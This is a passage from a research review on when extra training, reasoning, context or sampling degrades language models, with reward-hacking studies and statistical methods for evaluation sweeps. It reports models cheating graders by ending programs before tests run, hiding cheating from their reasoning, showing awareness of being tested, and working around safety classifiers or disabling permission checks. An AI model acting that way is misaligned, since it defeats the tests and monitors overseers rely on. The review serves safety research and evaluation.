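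Reward hacking may also lead to worse behavior elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with exploitable graders. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the models that discovered the hacks later misbehaved in unrelated tests. The Anthropic models had first learned about the hacks from their prompts or from invented documents. The documents alone didn't increase misbehavior, which suggests that the later training was responsible.

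Golechha and colleagues at AISI repeated the experiment with four open-weight models. The programming tasks allowed three kinds of cheating, such as ending the program before the tests ran. When the prompt described the hacks but prohibited their use, all four models learned to cheat under most of the settings tried. When only documents described the hacks, both Olmo models learned to cheat but both GPT-OSS models didn't.

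Wider misbehavior was much less consistent. Among the Olmo models that had learned from documents alone, the highest overall score was 12.8%, averaged over six tests. That model's 65% rate on one test, which measures whether it will frame a colleague, accounts for 10.8 of those 12.8 points. A second run of the same model scored 39% on that test. The average is a poor summary of behavior that appears in one situation and hardly at all in others.

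The researchers also trained comparison models on the same tasks with the hacks disabled, to separate the effect of cheating from that of additional training. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more when it could cheat. The evidence for the smaller one is weaker because its comparison model also became slightly worse. Unlike in Anthropic's experiment, the documents had already increased misbehavior in the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models before reinforcement learning began. Comparing the larger Olmo model only with its original version would therefore wrongly attribute all of the increase to reward hacking.

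The study provides limited evidence about how misbehavior changes during training, because the researchers tested every checkpoint for it in only one run. In the others, they chose a checkpoint just after cheating had peaked, so those runs can't show whether misbehavior would have grown or faded with more steps. Cheating didn't always increase steadily. In several long runs, the reward fell almost to zero before the model learned to cheat again, more reliably than before. A test during the dip would have suggested that the problem had gone away.

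Other studies suggest much of the change can happen early in training. Anthropic tested checkpoints during training on documents about reward hacking and found that most of the change in cheating came within the first 64 steps (about 59 million tokens). *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) normally used 24 steps of reinforcement learning on programming problems with exploitable tests. It reports that earlier training on documents describing reward hacking as compatible with good behavior didn't prevent wider misbehavior.

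Reward hacking doesn't always have such broad effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. The model scored 0% on the main test of misbehavior, so the researchers looked for subtler signs, such as deception. This result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's, because a model may learn something different from imitating examples of cheating than from discovering that cheating is rewarded.

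### When a correct reward makes answers too similar

Training can do harm even when the grader is right. Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more likely, so a model's answers become more alike. In an early version of Verma's search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Nearly identical answers get nearly identical rewards, so GRPO has little to compare.

In another of Verma's experiments, training raised accuracy on the first attempt by about 2 points but lowered the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right by about 3. The trained model was therefore worse for a developer who can check all 64 answers, though better for a user who sees only one. This loss could come from the training process even if the reward has no flaw.

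Verma first tried giving the agent a bonus for keeping its answers varied. A small bonus didn't stop the fall in entropy, and a large one made the text incoherent. Clip-Cov, a more targeted method, worked better. It skips the update for about 0.02% of tokens, those where training most strongly reinforces a choice the model already favors. With this method, entropy declined slowly from about 0.73 toward 0.64.

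Longer training appeared to help that version of the agent. Between steps 500 and 750, its accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another. But each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to roughly three more correct answers in the first set and two in the second.

### More pretraining before fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune it, for instance to follow instructions. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that more pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. The paper compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights, after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several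 benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They conclude from experiments and theory that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. A simple formula illustrates the idea:

error after fine-tuning = error before + s × c²

Here, s is the model's sensitivity and c is the size of the change in its weights. The next table uses invented numbers and ignores what the model gains from fine-tuning.

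| Pretraining | Error before | Sensitivity (s) | After a small change (c = 0.1) | After a large change (c = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 2.50 | 1.0 | 2.510 | 2.590 |
| Longer | 2.48 | 1.5 | 2.495 | 2.615 |

The model with more pretraining starts out better and stays better if fine-tuning changes it a little, but becomes worse if fine-tuning changes it a lot, even with no reward to exploit. If this explanation is right, extra pretraining steps make the model more sensitive to change, and the distance it moves in fine-tuning determines the harm.

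The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, should then affect the result. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines this effect. As its title suggests, *Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* recommends changing pretraining itself by leaving out the usual reduction of the learning rate.

The learning rate also complicates comparisons between early and late checkpoints, because it normally changes along with the number of steps. OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight, so the result may not apply to larger models trained on far fewer tokens per weight. A loss of about 2% is a good reason to test several checkpoints after fine-tuning, but it isn't enough to assume that shorter pretraining is better.

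### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

In theory, a KL penalty limits the damage from extra steps. The best possible model under the RLHF formula gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀ × exp(r/β)

where r is the answer's reward. Once training reaches that model, further steps have no reason to move it. If one answer earns 1 point more than another, its odds relative to the other increase by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1, and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. When β is 0.001, the factor is exp(1,000), which is hardly a limit at all.

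In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics problems, using a penalty of 0.001. The prompts contained a shortcut that earned the reward without solving the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward reached about 0.9 within about 50 steps. The model's score without the shortcut peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. GRPO-style training rescales rewards, so the factor of exp(1,000) doesn't apply exactly, but a penalty this small didn't prevent the harm.

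Golechha and colleagues found that models generally took longer to learn to cheat when the penalty was larger. But in two runs of the smaller Olmo model, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.02 left the cheating rate about the same and made the model less likely to mention the cheating in its reasoning, so someone monitoring the reasoning would catch fewer cases. The researchers don't treat this as a general effect, because they made few such comparisons.

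Deng and colleagues instead limited the direction of the updates. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples and identified the main directions in which its weights changed. They then removed the part of each later update that fell outside those directions. The table compares this method with ordinary training and with two methods that favor smoother, more stable updates.

| Method | Highest true score | After one pass | After two passes |
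|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The differences are large but come from a preliminary study of one small model and one shortcut. The method may also delay reward hacking rather than prevent it. The versions with five and ten directions avoided it for only about 200 steps, while the version with one direction had still not begun reward hacking after 400.

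### Stopping early

Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have kept Deng and colleagues' model at about 0.505 instead of zero. Stopping Verma's agent at step 500 would have avoided the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. The training reward was still rising in both cases, so a developer can find the best stopping point only by measuring what people want.

Other training statistics may not help. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor a model's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones predicted its win rate among models of the same size. A separate set of questions works better, but only if it is large enough and doesn't share the reward's flaw. Stopping early gives up progress when the reward is sound, as in the corrected story experiment, where accuracy rose to 72%.

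### Correcting the reward or the instructions

A better reward addresses the cause directly, but the developer first has to find the flaw in the old one. Anthropic hypothesizes that updated training environments made biased reasoning less common in its newer models.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes a way to expose such flaws without changing any weights. One language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions for another and keeps the versions that earn more reward. The researchers used three deliberately flawed rewards. One rewarded the model for agreeing with users' delusions if the users trusted AI, but for correcting the delusions if the users were skeptical.

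The optimized instructions generally increased reward hacking and lowered the true reward. So optimizing against a flawed reward can do harm even when the weights stay fixed. But the researchers had told the rewriting model to look for hacks, so the results don't show how often it would find them without that instruction.

The instructions often described the hack in plain language, whereas models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning. When another language model deleted the instructions describing the hack, cheating fell and the true reward rose. The researchers told that model which hack to remove, which made its task easier than removing an unknown flaw. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as prompt optimization, so a developer could use prompt optimization to look for flaws before starting a long training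 run.

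## How to test a model across reasoning, context, samples and training steps

A sweep can show whether more of a resource makes a model worse. It involves running one test at several levels of the resource while keeping everything else fixed. The hard parts are ruling out other explanations and asking enough questions to distinguish a decline from chance. Evaluators now run large sweeps of token budgets, but mostly to measure a model's best performance, so their scores often can't reveal a decline.

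### Choosing levels and recording what the model used

Testers should space the levels by a constant factor, because the effect of computation often grows with the logarithm of the amount used. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on its cybersecurity tasks by about the same number of points. Testing at 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 reasoning tokens takes four measurements, while covering the same range in equal steps of 4,000 tokens would take 16.

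The top level should go beyond expected use. OpenAI built new tests from incidents because its existing ones had missed them, and it says a test should match the length of real runs. To judge whether a range is wide enough, McFadyen and colleagues calculate how steeply the score is still rising at the largest budget, B:

g = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀ 2

If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 61% with 10 million, g is about 3.3 points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a curve as nearly level when g is below 1, a gain of less than 0.3 points from the last doubling. They can measure changes this small because both scores come from the same runs. Separate runs at each budget would need an enormous number of questions.

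For every answer, the tester should record how much reasoning was requested, how much the model used, the total context length and whether the model hit a limit. Gema and colleagues plotted accuracy against the average number of tokens used at each requested budget, which keeps the comparison controlled but shows how much the lengths differed. Saving random seeds also helps. Liu could recreate every test input from its seed and count the contradictions in each one afterwards.

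Replaying finished runs gives part of a curve with little extra compute. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) recorded whether each agent run succeeded and how many tokens it used, then calculated the success rate under a range of token limits. On the benchmark InterCode, gains slowed markedly after about 150,000 tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replayed runs on security tasks with a cap of $0.80 each. DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget, but its original runs already had a low limit, so the cap removed little.

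A curve made this way can't fall, and neither can one scored by the best answer so far. To look for harm, the tester has to save the answer the model would have given at each point, even if an earlier one was better.

### A control for each resource

| Resource | Control | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Budgets in random order, with the same questions at each | Blaming length for the difficulty of the questions |
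| Context | Visible neutral text of equal length, with the needed facts in the same place | Blaming length for the effect of competing text |
| Samples | A judge that played no part in choosing the answer | Counting the first judge's errors as quality |
| Training | Checkpoints from several training runs | Blaming extra steps for a chance event in one run |

Random order matters for reasoning because a company may change its service during a test. If the tester runs all the low budgets on Monday and all the high ones on Friday, an update on Wednesday would look like an effect of reasoning. With random budgets, the tester can also estimate the effect of the tokens themselves:

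effect per token = (change in accuracy) / (change in tokens used)

Suppose asking a model for more reasoning raises its average reasoning length from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and lowers its accuracy from 80% to 77%. The estimated loss is 1 percentage point per thousand extra tokens. This estimate is valid only if the request affects accuracy solely by lengthening the reasoning, which the tester can check by cutting finished traces short.

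A test of longer context should include both neutral and competing text, since they had very different effects in Liu's experiments. The position of the needed fact can vary between questions, but it should stay the same across all versions of a given question.

The number of samples is the easiest resource to sweep, because one large set of answers provides every smaller number. Suppose a tester draws N answers to a question and ranks them from the lowest judge score (1) to the highest (N). If a developer had drawn only n of them, the answer with rank i would have been the winner with probability

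C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting each answer's true quality by this probability gives the expected result of best-of-n. The top-ranked answer has a weight of n/N, so with 128 answers it has half the total weight at n = 64 and all of it at n = 128. Estimates therefore depend on very few answers when n is close to N, so N should be several times the largest n you want to estimate.

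In tests across training steps, the number of runs matters as much as the number of questions, because a decline may occur in only one run. If the change in accuracy between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, a tester needs about five runs for an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 5 points.

### How many questions a sweep needs

To compare two levels using different questions at each, the number needed per level is about

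n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², which limits false alarms to 5% and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 80% to 75%, the formula gives

7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

Many published tests are far smaller. With 100 questions per level, a tester could reliably detect a fall from 80% only if it were about 18 points or more.

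Asking the same questions at both levels reduces the number, because most questions come out the same way each time and only the changes carry information. If c is the share of questions whose result changes and d is the fall in accuracy, the number needed is

n = 7.85 × (c − d²) / d²

The table applies this to the same fall of 5 points.

| Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Questions needed |
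|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 1,090 |
| 15% | 10% | 780 |
| 10% | 5% | 460 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 310 |

The top row assumes that a model's results at the two levels are unrelated, so pairing has no advantage. Liu used a paired method, McNemar's test, on 1,000 knowledge questions. With 7,500 hidden tokens, one model scored 42.4% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.5%). Comparing such intervals would miss small declines that a paired test can detect.

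Several answers per question reduce the number of questions further. Let w be the average variance of a model's answers to one question, and t² the variance of the true effect between questions. With k answers per question at each level,

n = 7.85 × (t² + 2w/k) / d²

If w is 0.06, t² is 0.01 and d is 0.05, a tester needs about 410 questions with one answer at each level, 126 with four or 55 with sixteen. The total number of answers across the two levels rises from about 820 to 1,008 and 1,760. Repeated sampling is therefore useful when questions are scarce, but otherwise adding new questions takes fewer answers. Measuring consistency always requires repeated answers to the same question.

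Testing for rare behaviors requires much larger samples. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 prompts per level, though a difference that small would be negligible in an accuracy test. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or started other agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. To detect a doubling from 0.01%, a tester would need about 235,000 prompts per level. A tester who saw no cases in 30,000 prompts could conclude only that the rate was probably below 0.01%.

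One alternative is to write prompts that provoke the behavior more often. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes only about 200 prompts per level. The result shows whether the resource affects the behavior on those prompts, but not how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use.

### False declines

A sweep with five levels and 20 tasks allows 80 comparisons between the lowest level and a higher one. If the resource has no effect and each comparison has a 5% false alarm rate, the tester should expect about four false alarms, half of them apparent declines. Dividing the 5% by 80 would prevent most of these, but detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would then take about 2,500 questions instead of 1,090.

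Gema and colleagues' main results include 90 trends, from five tasks, nine models and two setups. They require that confidence intervals not overlap, which gives a false alarm rate of only about 0.6% for two levels chosen in advance. Chance alone would therefore produce an average of about 0.25 false declines among the 90 trends, far fewer than the number of declines they found.

Picking which levels to compare after seeing the scores is riskier. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% at each of five levels, and a tester asks 1,090 different questions at each. The best and worst scores will differ by an average of 2.8 points by chance alone. Picking the peak after seeing the scores exaggerates overthinking for the same reason.

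A report should still give the whole curve and its worst point, because some users will run the model at that level. The tester can then ask new questions at the worst level and at one comparison level chosen in advance, and report the difference on those questions as the estimate of the decline. This requires much less testing than making the original sweep large enough for 80 strict comparisons.

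Averages over tasks can also hide declines on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models are better overall but do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. The same could happen between two reasoning budgets, so a sweep should include results for each task.

### Varying two resources together

In ordinary use, these resources rarely increase one at a time. AISI compared the tokens agents needed with the time people needed on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. Token use grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that took people ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. The extra tokens add to the agent's reasoning and also lengthen the context for every later step.

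Separate sweeps can miss harm that appears only when both increase. In an invented example, a tester asks the same questions at two levels of reasoning, with and without neutral text in the context:

| | No added text | 128,000 tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning | 80% | 76% |
| High reasoning | 85% | 68% |

From the top left, more reasoning alone adds 5 points and more context alone removes 4. If the effects added up, accuracy with both would be 81%. It is 68%, because more reasoning, which helps with a short context, lowers accuracy with a long one. Statisticians call this 13-point gap an interaction.

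This two-by-two design needs relatively few questions to detect a large interaction. Detecting the gap in the example takes about 320 questions per cell, even with different questions in each. An interaction of 5 points takes about 2,000 per cell, because it combines the random errors of four scores instead of two. A fifth cell, with intermediate amounts of both, would help reveal a peak between the low and high settings. Another useful cell combines low reasoning with enough neutral text to match the total length of the high-reasoning runs. If that also lowers accuracy, the longer context may explain some of the harm from reasoning.

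Testing every combination of four resources at five levels each would take 625 conditions. Varying one resource at a time from a shared starting point takes 17, and a two-by-two test of the most worrying pair adds only a few more.

A fixed token budget can also be split between longer reasoning and more samples. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared one long run with many independent runs, testing four agent systems on four benchmarks with 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measured quality in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The best of ten independent runs has a 10 in 11 chance of beating one more run, so each tenfold increase in runs is worth 400 points. The agents kept improving in long runs, but their gains eventually fell below that rate, and starting new runs became the better use of tokens, provided the best run could be identified.

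### What developers and evaluators do now

AISI has done the most extensive work on token budgets. For a long time it limited models to 2.5 million tokens per cybersecurity task, partly to keep them comparable. According to AISI, success rates without that limit are so high that it can't calculate a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of leading models, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks. It also warns that its samples in an earlier cybersecurity study were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

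The sweeps by McFadyen and colleagues measure the effect of letting an agent work for longer, but not of longer reasoning at each step or a very long context, which also matter for finding harm. They used high reasoning effort throughout, with a fixed budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call. They note that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks at that budget, which is a good reason to test other budgets. They also replaced earlier text with a summary whenever the context exceeded 130,000 tokens.

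Developers publish some capability results by effort level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally said that the model did best at "max" effort on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, but Anthropic corrected this to "high" two days later. A test run only at "max" would miss this kind of result. According to Digital Applied (2026), the same card also compares scores across effort levels on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark.

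Safety results often come as a single figure. According to the summary of Anthropic's September card, Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The summary doesn't break these results down by reasoning effort, though effort changed how often several earlier models declined to answer. Anthropic's tests also use the final version of the model unless the card says otherwise, so most of the results don't show how a behavior changed during training.

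Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. A result from one effort level isn't enough to tell whether more reasoning increases this awareness. If it does, a safety test that compares effort levels could be misleading, because a model might behave better at high effort only because it recognizes the test more often.

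Developers sometimes assume that results from one setting apply to another. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said it had not rerun its safety tests on the version that uses parallel computation because it considered the ordinary reasoning version's results strong proxies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its evaluation approach. Reusing a method makes models easier to compare, but it also repeats any gaps in the levels of reasoning, context, sampling or training tested.

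### What a full sweep would cost

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The next table estimates the cost of testing a model on 500 questions at these prices, assuming that the model uses its whole reasoning budget and that repeated text is not discounted.

| Sweep | Design | Cost |
|---|---|---|
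| Reasoning | 4 answers at each of 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens | $6,800 |
| Context | 1 answer of 2,000 tokens at each of 1,000, 8,000, 64,000 and 512,000 tokens, with neutral and with competing text | $5,000 |
| Samples | 128 answers of 4,000 tokens | $10,200 |
| Reasoning and context together | 1 answer at 4,000 and 64,000 tokens of reasoning, with 1,000 and 128,000 tokens of context | $3,800 |

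Testing one behavior costs about $26,000 in total, and testing 20 costs roughly half a million dollars. The highest reasoning level accounts for three quarters of the cost of the reasoning sweep. A tester can save money by taking fewer answers at that level, but the result will be less precise where harm may be most likely.

Cutting a reasoning trace at four widely spaced points would show roughly how a model's behavior changes as it reasons, for a fraction of the price of closely spaced cuts. Guan and colleagues generated 70.5 billion tokens to test six models at closely spaced cuts, which would cost about $2.8 million at Fable 5.2's output price. By a rough calculation, the reasoning traces made up only about 1% of those tokens, and nearly all the rest were repeated answers at each cut.

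Testing for rare behaviors and testing on long tasks are also expensive. A reasoning sweep with 23,500 prompts at each of the four levels would cost about $80,000, and a sweep large enough to detect a behavior's rate doubling from 0.01% to 0.02% would cost about $800,000. An agent run of 100 million tokens costs at least $800, even if every token is input, so five runs on each of 100 tasks would cost at least $400,000 at that length alone.

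Outsiders can't test a model across training steps because they don't have the checkpoints. The developer can test several checkpoints from its main training run for little more than the cost of running the questions. Training a leading model five times would be far too expensive, so developers have to estimate how much results vary between runs by repeating the training of smaller models or short stages of training.
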